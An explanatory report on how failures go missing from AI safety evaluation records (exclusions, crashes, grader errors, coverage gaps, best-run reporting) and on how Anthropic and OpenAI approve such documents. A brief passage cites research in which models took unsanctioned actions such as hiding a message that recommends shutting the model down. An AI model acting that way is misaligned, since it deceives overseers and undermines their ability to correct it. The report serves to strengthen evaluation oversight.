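# Governance of AI safety evaluation records: sign-off, exclusions and test coverage

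## What an evaluation record contains and how a failure can go missing from it

AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release and publish some of the results. They check, for instance, whether a model will help a user commit fraud, knows enough biology to assist a weapons maker, or deceives the people who run it. The published result is often a rate, such as the percentage of cases in which the model gave harmful help.

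Each such rate is based on an evaluation record, which is everything a developer keeps about a test: the plan, the test items (the individual questions, tasks or scenarios given to the model), the model version, the settings, the transcripts of what the model wrote and did, the scores, and notes on anything people removed or approved. A failure is a result that counts against the model's safety, such as giving harmful help or showing a dangerous skill. Failures can go missing at almost every stage between the plan and publication, some for good reasons.

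### The documents

The public learns of results mainly through the system card, a document about a model's testing that the developer publishes around the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, is dated 1 September 2026, covers pre-deployment tests in seven areas and runs to more than 200 pages. Some companies call this document a model card, and the term can vary even within one company. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 lists a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

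Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, formally published in 2019) so that developers, users and policy makers could compare models on ethics and fairness as well as on the usual performance measures. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the original card as a page or two long. The card's template has no dedicated place for safety testing, as Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out in *EvalCards* (2025).

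A risk report appears periodically and gives the company's overall judgement of the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, discusses threat models (ways harm could occur) one at a time, starting with sabotage, about which it makes numbered claims. System cards and risk reports rely on each other. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to its August risk report for the reasons. Checking that rating requires both documents, and the public version of the August report is partly redacted.

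A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is meant to support a decision, so it has to exist before the decision. A system card can supply evidence for a safety case but isn't necessarily one, because a list of test results, however long, is not an argument that the system is safe enough.

### One test from plan to table

A hypothetical company is about to release a chat model and wants to know how often the model will write a usable scam message for a stranger. Its team plans a test of 200 items, each a request for such a message, and will give each item to the model once. Each attempt at an item is called a run. A run counts as a failure if the model writes a usable scam message, and as a pass if it refuses or gives a useless answer.

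A failure can go missing from the record before the model has answered anything. The plan lists requests in English, Spanish and Hindi, but nobody on the team reads Hindi, the Spanish items need another draft and the release date is close, so all 200 finished items are in English. If the model writes scams freely in Hindi, the record will not include that failure. Readers could not learn which languages were tested from a line in the card saying that the model supports forty, since, as Dhar and colleagues note, a claim of multilingual support does not establish which languages anyone tested.

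Next the team chooses the model version and the settings. Training produces many saved versions of a model, called snapshots, and Anthropic states that the results in its card of 1 September come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. That rule is sensible because users get the final version, but it means the company may never publish results from earlier snapshots. In the invented test, an early snapshot fails 30 of the 200 items, and the company trains the model further and never publishes those failures. A reader who knew about them might wonder whether the extra training taught the model to refuse scams in general or only requests that resemble the test.

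The format of the questions can hide as much as the choice of version. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its model o3 on virology troubleshooting questions that asked for a single correct option. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which developed the questions, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. The easier format may have hit its ceiling and hidden a gain in a dangerous skill. The episode gives no evidence of concealment, since SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report.

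Some test runs crash. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes a software package called Inspect for running such tests. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect stops the whole test at the first error by default, but a tester can set it to tolerate errors in, say, up to 10 per cent of the items. The crashed items then get no score. A tester can also have Inspect retry items that crash, but UK AISI warns that if only certain kinds of item trigger the error, the model gets extra attempts at exactly those items.

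In the invented test, 8 of the 200 runs crash and the team leaves them out of the results. Whether this skews the results depends on which runs crashed. The model writes a long message when it complies, which counts as a failure, and only two lines when it refuses. If long answers cause the crashes, most of the missing runs are failures.

A second language model grades the 192 surviving transcripts and produces no readable verdict on two of them. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* includes a worked example of how Inspect handles such cases. The model gets one of four items right and one wrong, the scoring code breaks on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because the denominator, the number of items or runs over which it calculates the rate, includes only the first two. The software counts the unscored item separately and keeps the error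 message with the item whose scoring failed. But if the model attempts an item twice, with one correct answer and one unreadable verdict, the default setting gives the item full marks and reports nothing unscored. The missing verdict then appears only in the scores of the individual attempts.

The grader marks 20 of the 190 graded runs as failures, and people then read the transcripts of those 20. They overturn 4 verdicts because the grader had mistaken a warning about scams for a scam. They also declare 10 items invalid, some because the wording was ambiguous and others because the request had leaked into the training data along with a model refusal. Dropping these items removes 6 of the 16 remaining failures. Removing an item, a run or a whole test from the reported result is called an exclusion.

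Inspect has functions for editing scores and invalidating items. An edited score keeps its old value and can include the editor's name and reason, as UK AISI's *Log Files* explains. The function for invalidating items records the time and author, with an optional reason, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*. These records depend on the people who use the software. When testers rescore a finished test, they can add the new scores beside the old ones, which is the default, or remove the old results and replace them, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. UK AISI also warns, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." The warning is about the danger of running code from strangers' logs, but it applies equally to treating a log as proof.

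That leaves 10 failures in 180 runs, or 5.6 per cent, about half the grader's initial rate of 10.5 per cent.

While drafting the card, the team considers a second test, in which the tester works up to the scam over several messages. The model failed this test a quarter of the time. The grader was new and sometimes disagreed with human readers, so the team leaves the test out until it works better, and readers of the card cannot tell that it exists. A milder option is to publish a result but discount it. Anthropic did this in its card of 1 September with a test of covert influence campaigns. A variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds, but the company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Outsiders can dispute that judgement because they can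 see the result.

An executive then signs off on the draft. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person or body that takes responsibility. An approver who looked at the record could catch any of the losses so far, but this executive gets only the draft and a one-page summary, and the second test appears in neither.

A redaction removes text from the public version of a document but leaves it in fuller versions, as when a reviewer cuts a paragraph on the phrasing that most often got the model to produce a scam. Anthropic redacts parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public plan of safety goals, for reasons that include protecting intellectual property and keeping details of its defences from attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the board, receive the whole text. Figures can also change after publication.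 In February 2026 Anthropic corrected the card for Opus 4.6 several times, changing one capability score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent, and listed the changes at the front.

### Honest and selective reasons

An exclusion is honest if it was made because of a fault in the test and would have been made whatever the model did, and selective if it depended on the result. Each loss in the invented test could be of either kind.

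| How the failure drops out | An honest reason | A selective reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes the item | No one on the team can check Hindi | Earlier models did badly in Hindi |
| An earlier version stays out of the table | Users never got that version | The table has the best of several near-final versions |
| The run crashes | A server outage hit runs at random | Long, compliant answers crashed and nobody reran them |
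| Reviewers overturn the verdict | The grader misread a warning as a scam | Reviewers reread only the failures |
| Reviewers declare the item invalid | The wording is ambiguous, or the answer leaked | Equally ambiguous items that the model passed stay in |
| The team drops the whole test | The grader is unreliable | The score would delay the launch |
| An editor redacts the text | The passage would teach scammers | The passage would embarrass the company |

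Some entries on the right don't require bad faith. The reviewers in the invented company read 20 transcripts carefully and corrected 4 mistakes. They didn't read the 170 that the grader had passed, where it may have missed scams just as easily. Because they skipped those, their corrections could only lower the rate, even though each one was right.

The published card lists "scam assistance, 180 items, 5.6 per cent", and that line would be the same for any mixture of the two columns. To tell the mixtures apart, a reader would have to know how many items the team started with, whether it wrote the rule for invalid items before or after seeing the scores, and whether it applied the rule to passes as well as failures. The rate and item count do not include this information, and better formatting would not add it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published results and rates how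 completely developers report them, acknowledges that a benchmark can score well on completeness while leaving out information that exists only in process records.

Some research teams publish enough detail for readers to distinguish failures from excluded attempts. *ETA* (2026), a paper on AI agents for physical tasks, classifies an attempt as invalid if the environment failed to start or a required service was down, but counts running out of time in a working environment as a system failure. It also requires the exclusion rules and the main denominator to be fixed before anyone sees results. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) includes a register that gives a reason for each removal. One entry covers 100 model calls that all returned responses but produced no usable reading, because a setting never reached the model and every response hit the length limit.

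The number of excluded runs matters as well as the rule for excluding them, because even a fair rule can remove more runs from one system than from another. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), the testers audited all 1,910 exchanges with a simulated user and found that 11 per cent of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. They excluded a run only from the measure that the error affected, and they reported the number of excluded runs for each configuration so that readers could compare systems. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a capability benchmark, accounts for all 1,300 official runs on its public tasks: 1,061 valid submissions, 94 files with formatting errors, 130 safety refusals and 15 other exclusions. One run in ten was therefore left out of the scores because it ended in a refusal. None of these four examples comes from a company's system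 card. They show that a team can account for its exclusions, but not how often AI companies do so for safety tests.

### Approval, removal and coverage

Three questions about a published result are easy to confuse, and an answer to one of them does not answer the others.

The public can hold the named approver of a document responsible, but the approver's signature doesn't show whether the document is complete. The executive in the example signed, in good faith, a card that was missing a whole test, and the signature would have looked the same if the test had been included.

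An exclusion log lists everything the company removed, with the reason, date, proposer, approver and effect on the result for each exclusion. The invented company's log would contain the crashed runs, the 10 invalid items and the abandoned second test. Tracing the overturned verdicts would also require the score history, because those runs stayed in the count and only their marks changed.

A failure can also go missing because nobody tested for it. Even a perfect exclusion log would omit the Hindi requests, because nobody tested them and there were no results to exclude. Test coverage is the share of the relevant risks, uses, languages, model versions and settings that the tests reached. A reader can judge it only by comparing the original plan with the ways people will use the model. Gaps in coverage are the only ones that outsiders can sometimes close without the company's help. Anyone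 who speaks Hindi and has an account could try a few scam requests in an afternoon, but could not find the 10 invalid items without the company's files.

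## How exclusions change a reported rate

Suppose a developer plans to test a model on 400 scenarios, each of which gives the model a chance to do something harmful. Twenty of the runs crash. Graders score the other 380, and reviewers then declare 30 of those scenarios invalid. The model failed 7 of the remaining 350, so the system card reports a failure rate of 2.0 per cent.

Of the 30 scenarios excluded as invalid, the graders had marked 10 as failures. Putting all 30 back would raise the count from 7 failures in 350 (2 per cent) to 17 in 380 (4.5 per cent), although the model's behaviour is the same in both cases. Which rate is better depends on whether the 30 scenarios were really invalid.

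A rate can also fall without any exclusions. If the team adds 400 easy scenarios and the model passes all of them, the same 7 failures are spread over 750 scored scenarios and the rate drops to 0.9 per cent. An exclusion log would not explain the drop, so the reader would need separate rates for the easy and hard scenarios.

### Bounds for missing results

If the card also disclosed that 50 of the 400 planned scenarios have no counted result, a reader could work out the best and worst cases. At best the model would have passed all 50, for a rate of 7/400, or 1.75 per cent. At worst it would have failed all 50, for a rate of 57/400, or 14.25 per cent. With N planned scenarios, f counted failures and m missing results, the general formula is:

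f/N ≤ rate over all planned scenarios ≤ (f + m)/N

The range is m/N wide, which here is 12.5 percentage points. A reader who knows only the published rate r and the missing share q can calculate the same limits as (1 − q)r and (1 − q)r + q.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) derives a general version of this bound and shows that its width equals the share of outcomes that are missing. More tests of the same kind don't narrow it. With 4,000 scenarios and 500 missing results, it would still be 12.5 points wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such limits worst-case bounds because they rest on no assumptions, and says that only better data, such as a dataset with fewer gaps, will improve them.

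One objection is that a range from 1.75 to 14.25 per cent is too wide to be useful. Manski reports that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. The usual alternative is to assume that results are missing at random, meaning that whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it was. Under that assumption, 2.0 per cent is a fair estimate for all 400 scenarios. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

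A reader could try something in between, for instance that the missing scenarios failed at most five times as often as the scored ones. The upper limit would then be 3.0 per cent. That sounds generous, but in this test it would be wrong, because a third of the 30 invalid scenarios were failures, nearly 17 times the scored rate. A little more disclosure does better than a guess:

| What the reader knows or accepts | Calculation | Failure rate |
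|---|---|---|
| Only the scored results | 7/350 | 2.0% |
| 50 planned scenarios have no counted result | 7/400 to 57/400 | 1.75% to 14.25% |
| As above, and the graders failed 10 of the 30 invalid ones | 17/400 to 37/400 | 4.25% to 9.25% |
| The 30 really were broken, so only the 20 crashes are missing | 7/370 to 27/370 | 1.9% to 7.3% |

The bounds do not protect against padding. Adding the 400 easy scenarios to the plan lowers the worst case from 14.25 to 7.1 per cent, although the same 50 results are missing.

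### Lost precision and bias

If the crashes happened at random, they made the reported rate somewhat less precise but did not bias it. The margin of error for a test of 350 scenarios is about 7 per cent wider than that for a test of 400. For 7 failures in 350, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard allowance for chance, runs from roughly 1 to 4 per cent.

Removing scenarios makes the reported failure rate wrong if they fail more or less often than the ones kept. The error is the removed share multiplied by the gap between the two groups' failure rates. For the 30 invalid scenarios, that is 30/380 × (33.3 − 2.0), or about 2.5 percentage points, which lowers the rate from 4.5 to 2.0 per cent. With ten times as many scenarios and the same pattern of removal, the interval around 2.0 per cent would shrink to about 1.6 to 2.5, making readers more confident in a figure that is still 2.5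 points too low.

Researchers sometimes argue that excluding records did not bias their results. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade how other models use software tools, obtained valid verdicts for 53,608 of 57,120 records. It excludes records whose verdicts were still blank after two retries, on the ground that the blanks were spread evenly across task structures and difficulty levels. This even spread is reasonable but indirect evidence, because a grader could fail on one particular kind of answer at every level of difficulty.

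The team in the invented test graded the scenarios before removing them, so it can check whether the removals were related to the outcome. If the reviewers had picked 30 of the 380 at random, they would have expected to remove one or two failures, and the chance of removing ten or more would have been below one in a million. The removals were therefore related to the outcome, but this doesn't show bad faith, because ambiguous wording could have confused the model into failing or led the grader to record a failure that never happened.

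If the team fixes its rule for invalid scenarios before grading, and people who can't see the grades apply it, they can't look harder for faults in the failures than in the passes. Even a fair rule can remove more failures than passes. The published rate then applies only to clearly worded scenarios, and the card should include this limit.

Clinical researchers handle this partly by registering their plans in public and partly through reporting rules. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance on writing trial protocols, treats the choice of whom to analyse as part of the plan. Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting finished trials. In the current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask authors to report important changes made after a trial began, including any unplanned analyses, and the reasons for them.

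### All planned cases or only completed ones

An intention-to-treat analysis of a randomised trial counts every patient in the group they were assigned to, including those who never took the drug. A per-protocol analysis counts only the patients who followed the plan. *Why intention-to-treat matters* describes these as answers to different questions. Intention-to-treat estimates the effect of prescribing a treatment, while per-protocol estimates its effect among people who stick to it. A per-protocol analysis can make the treatment look better than it is, because patients who take every pill may well be healthier in other ways too.

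AI testers face a similar choice between counting all planned cases and counting only completed ones. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives both figures for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a set of mathematics problems. In 8.6 per cent of cases, the model hit its length limit before it reached a final answer. Its error rate was 31.2 per cent excluding those cases and 37.1 per cent counting them as errors. The upper-bound formula gives the same second figure (0.914 × 0.312 + 0.086 = 0.371). The paper calls the first figure performance conditional on termination, meaning the error rate when the model finishes. The second figure is more useful to someone who relies on the model, because they are also affected when it fails to give an answer.

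The fixed denominator carries over from intention-to-treat analysis in medicine, but the analogy is limited. Intention-to-treat exists mainly to protect a comparison between randomised groups, and a single model's failure rate involves no such groups. The analogy is closer when a card compares two models on the same scenarios. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns of problems when the frequency or causes of dropout differ between groups, and two models can easily crash at different rates or for different reasons.

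Unlike doctors, AI testers can rerun a crashed scenario, so they also need a rule for when to do so. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, retried a task only after a network failure, never because of its result. It kept one run for each of seven models on each of 120 tasks, 840 in all. The paper states that these are not all the attempts made, so the scores do not measure how reliably a model succeeds the first time.

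Counting every patient can be the less cautious choice in a trial that aims to show a new drug is no worse than an old one. *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains that including patients who didn't take their drug properly blurs the difference between the groups, which makes it easier to conclude that an inferior drug is no worse. The same problem arises when a developer claims that its new model is no more dangerous than the last one. If the old model fails 7 of 350 working scenarios and the new one fails 14, the gap is 2.0 percentage points. If the team also counts 50 broken scenarios that neither model can fail, the gap narrows to 1.75 points. Publishing both analyses takes little effort, and when they disagree, readers can see that the exclusions affect the result.

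### A flow table for AI tests

CONSORT includes a flow diagram that tracks patients through a trial. Hopewell and colleagues ask investigators to report how many patients in each group were randomised, treated as intended and analysed, and to give the reason for every loss and exclusion after randomisation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* distinguishes patients the investigators lost from patients they chose to exclude. The same distinction applies to the invented test, where the team lost 20 scenarios to crashes and chose to drop 30.

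The table below presents the diagram's content for the invented test. It also assumes that the team drafted 460 scenarios and removed 60 duplicates before it finalized the plan.

| Stage in a clinical trial | Stage in an AI test | Scenarios left | Removed at this stage | Known failures among those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed for enrolment | Drafted | 460 | None | None |
| Randomised | In the fixed plan | 400 | 60 duplicates | Never run |
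| Received the treatment | Ran to the end | 380 | 20 crashes | Unknown |
| Completed follow-up | Received a grade | 380 | None | None |
| In the main analysis | In the published rate | 350 | 30 invalid | 10 |

The last column is an addition to CONSORT. A trial team often cannot know what happened to patients who dropped out, but an AI team that graded its scenarios before removing them still has the results. A comparison of two models would need a separate set of counts for each model.

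There is some evidence that participant flow diagrams improve the reporting of exclusions. *Adherence to participant flow diagrams in trials on postoperative pain management* covers 570 trials in patients who had a hip or knee replaced. Of the 330 trials without an adequate flow diagram, 45 per cent gave no reason for excluding patients after randomisation. Of the 240 with one, every trial either gave reasons or had excluded nobody. The diagrams may not account for the whole difference, because careful authors probably both draw the diagram and explain their exclusions, and an adequate diagram includes a space for the reasons.

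An AI study can keep such a ledger even when it makes many queries. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* accounts for 52,988 attempts to query models in its original campaigns. Of these, 52,574 received a response, 413 failed in transmission and one has no recorded outcome.

### Zero failures

If the model had passed all 350 scored scenarios, the card would show a failure rate of zero. But a model that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass 350 in a row about 70 per cent of the time.

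When a system passes all n tests, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the limit. For 350 scenarios the limit is 0.86 per cent, so a company whose system passed them all could still see about 8,600 failures in a million similar requests.

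*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. That advice also suits AI tests. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested models for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own initiative that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. Their first tests typically produced no cases, but the behaviour appeared when they altered the tests to draw it out, so the zeros reflected the design of the scenarios as well as the models.

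Reviewers can also easily produce a zero by excluding failures. If they had excluded the 7 remaining failures in the invented test as well, the card would have shown no failures in 343 scenarios, with an upper limit of 0.87 per cent. The calculation would be correct but the limit would be useless, because the rule of three assumes that nobody chose the sample by looking at the results.

### Repeated runs and the best run

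A language model can answer the same request differently each time. If a scenario has a one in ten chance of failing on each run, a single run will probably not show the failure, but ten runs will include at least one failure about 65 per cent of the time. A card therefore has to state whether its rate is the share of runs that failed or the share of scenarios that failed at least once.

Running 350 scenarios ten times does not produce 3,500 independent results, because runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, cites Miller (2024), which found that error margins that allowed for repetition were sometimes more than three times as large as the usual ones. Using n = 3,500 in the rule of three could likewise give an upper limit that is far too low.

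The same paper notes that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the published gap between two models. A developer could therefore lower its reported failure rate by repeating the test and publishing only the best result. Suppose every scenario has a 2 per cent chance of failure on each run, and the team runs all 350 scenarios five times. It should expect about 7 failures in each pass, but the pass with the fewest will have about 4 on average. A card that reports only that pass will show a failure rate of around 1.1 per cent, and its exclusion log may be empty if the team regards the other four passes as practice runs.

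Selection can also raise a reported rate. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that testers who adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves have probably found a version in which it misbehaves unusually often. If they then remove one feature, such as a threat to replace the model, misbehaviour will tend to fall whether or not the threat had any effect. Järviniemi and colleagues guarded against this by testing changes on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario.

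### Which way an exclusion pushes the result

The same kind of removal can make a model look more or less dangerous, depending on what the test measures. Suppose a model solves 60 of the 100 tasks in a capability test, and 20 of the others turn out to be impossible. Removing those 20 raises its score from 60 to 75 per cent. If the test measures a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, a developer that left the impossible tasks in would understate the risk.

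If 10 of 200 attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help succeed, the success rate is 5.0 per cent. If reviewers then remove 6 of the successful attempts as unrealistic, the rate falls to 2.1 per cent (4 of 194). As with the scam test, the correction is one-sided unless the reviewers also checked whether the 190 failed attempts were realistic.

Conventions for scoring broken runs have the same problem. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) tests models on programming problems, runs each one 16 times, and scores every crashed, empty or cut-off answer as zero while keeping it in the denominator. If a record is missing or duplicated, the researchers withhold the result. This is admirably strict for a claim about skill, but in a test of harmful behaviour a zero means that the model did nothing wrong. If the invented team scored its 50 missing scenarios as zero, it would report 1.75 per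 cent, the lowest rate the data allow. The effect of reporting the best of several runs also depends on the test. In a test of refusals, it makes a model look better than it is, but in a test of dangerous skills the highest score is the cautious one to publish, because an attacker can keep trying.

### Coverage

An evaluation can have an exclusion rate of zero and still have incomplete coverage. Suppose a company lists ten categories of hazard but writes scenarios for only eight of them, 50 for each. If all 400 scenarios run, the reviewers find no fault with any of them and the model passes every one, the exclusion rate is zero and the score is perfect, but the company has no test results for the other two categories.

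The result is weaker for each of the eight tested categories than for all eight together. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 per cent on the failure rate across all 400 scenarios. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, for drug trials, that the rule also applies to subgroups, and here the limit for a single category of 50 scenarios is 6 per cent. The failure rate in each of the two untested categories could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so if all ten categories count equally, the average could be as high as 20 per cent even if the model never fails in the other eight. This is the same worst-case bound as before, applied to missing categories instead of missing scenarios.

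The original test was missing 50 of its 400 scenarios, an exclusion rate of 12.5 per cent, and might still have covered all ten categories. But if the 30 invalid scenarios were the only ones about poisoning, removing them left that hazard untested, and a reader could discover this only if the card gave counts for each category.

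## Who signs off evaluation documents at the AI companies

An approver who received the list of 30 invalid scenarios might notice that it contained every scenario about poisoning. The company's own rules determine whether anyone receives such a list before publication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published rules on who approves what. These rules are promises, and they give only limited evidence of what happens in the week before a launch.

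A sign-off can apply to a judgement, such as "the risk of harmful help is low", or to a number that may support it, such as "7 failures in 350 scenarios". Vouching for the number is a separate job because it means checking that 350 was the right denominator. The companies' rules are much more specific about who approves the judgement than about who vouches for the number.

### How Anthropic approves a risk report

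Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version in less than five months, so any claim about the policy needs a version number. The policy's approval procedure applies to risk reports, which Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months.

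Specialists at Anthropic assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and points that need more evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make the decisions on any resulting release or further development.

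After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal comments. If a colleague had commented that the team dropped 30 scenarios for a poor reason, both bodies should therefore receive that comment. But the colleague might not know about the 30 scenarios, because the procedure doesn't require the drafters to list them.

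Normally the board and the Trust learn of the decision without voting on it. But both must explicitly approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, which takes competitors' models into account. Anthropic might argue, for example, that releasing a model adds little danger because rival models already offer the same help. The company says it considers competitors because if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The extra approval is sensible, because a company could defend almost any release with marginal risk analysis once a competitor had gone first.

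The policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major" role. The decision may fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer is also one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough.

System cards don't follow this process. The policy mentions them several times, mostly to distinguish them from risk reports, but names no one who approves them. This matters most when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two risk reports, because it must then publish an analysis of that model's risks, which it can publish in a system card. The officer must approve the deployment decision, so a senior person is responsible for the launch, but the policy makes no one responsible for the tables in the card.

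### Redactions, outside reviewers and staff who object

Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report for reasons including legal obligations and personal privacy. Since July, the company has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full final report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions.

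Before July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full text. Anthropic said it made the change because some information could be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share with so many people, especially as the company grows. As a result, fewer employees can compare the full and public versions, a comparison that Anthropic itself presents as a safeguard. The full text still has 200 readers, which is a lot of people who could object.

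The 200 readers would not catch an exclusion made before the specialists start drafting, because the full and public versions would match. If a team drops 30 scenarios at that stage, both versions have the same 2.0 per cent failure rate.

An external review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The Trust, which is outside management, can also request a review when neither condition applies.

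Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic consults the board on the choice of reviewer, and the Trust has to approve that choice.

The reviewers get the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it might later require this. It calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

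Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, its reasoning is sound and its redactions are reasonable. They may publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential information. They receive the report and some answers to their questions, but are not guaranteed access to the transcripts or scores. A careful reviewer could still ask for a list of exclusions and tell the public if Anthropic refused.

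Employees who think the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. These protections are decent, but they apply to breaches of the policy, and removing scenarios without recording them does not clearly breach it. An employee who objected to a suspicious exclusion would have to rely on Anthropic's general statement that it intends its risk reports to be candid.

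About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedural commitments. The check does not assess the substance of the decisions. The reviewer could confirm that two executives approved a report and that the board received it, but has no rule on denominators to check against.

Anthropic's public log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a self-review from October 2024, which gives some evidence of how the company kept to an earlier version of its policy. The review lists four lapses, all in testing. The company finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in steps. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy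 required.

Anthropic judged that none of the four lapses posed more than minimal risk, and it changed the policy in response to three of them. For example, it extended the required interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. The admission counts in Anthropic's favour, but the episode also suggests that companies are most likely to break and then relax specific rules about tests.

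### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs before deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safeguards a model needs depend on its capability level. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. At the Critical level, where a model could open up new routes to severe harm, the safeguards must also cover development.

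OpenAI made the board committee an independent oversight body in 2024, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases, and together with the full board it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns. Anthropic's board has less power under the ordinary risk report procedure, because it learns of the decision afterwards. However, the leaders who brief OpenAI's committee choose what to show it. If they present a rate of 2.0 per cent, the committee may not learn how many scenarios the team started with unless it thinks to ask.

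Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, an internal signature is of little use to the public unless outsiders can check the basis for it.

OpenAI now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, including those for models under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI describes it as overlapping with the older *Preparedness Framework*, and says it will continue to use and develop the older one for practices that go beyond the law. In September 2026 the company added guidelines for safety cases and said it was working on a further framework to codify them.

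### Safety cases for training

The September guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training of a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

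*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the approval rules in detail. Once the safety case is ready, someone else looks for flaws in its argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

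The dissent report is a stronger check than Anthropic's open request for staff comments because its author is assigned to find weaknesses. How likely it is to expose a bad exclusion depends on what the author can read. An author given only the finished safety case would be in much the same position as the executive who approved the scam test.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address that problem. Under the guidelines, auditors should have enough access to verify the safety case, and the company should keep records of its agents' actions during training, evaluation and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions write-once storage as one way to do this. If a team ran 400 scenarios and reported on 350, an auditor with those records could find the other 50, but would still need an exclusion log to learn why the team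 left them out.

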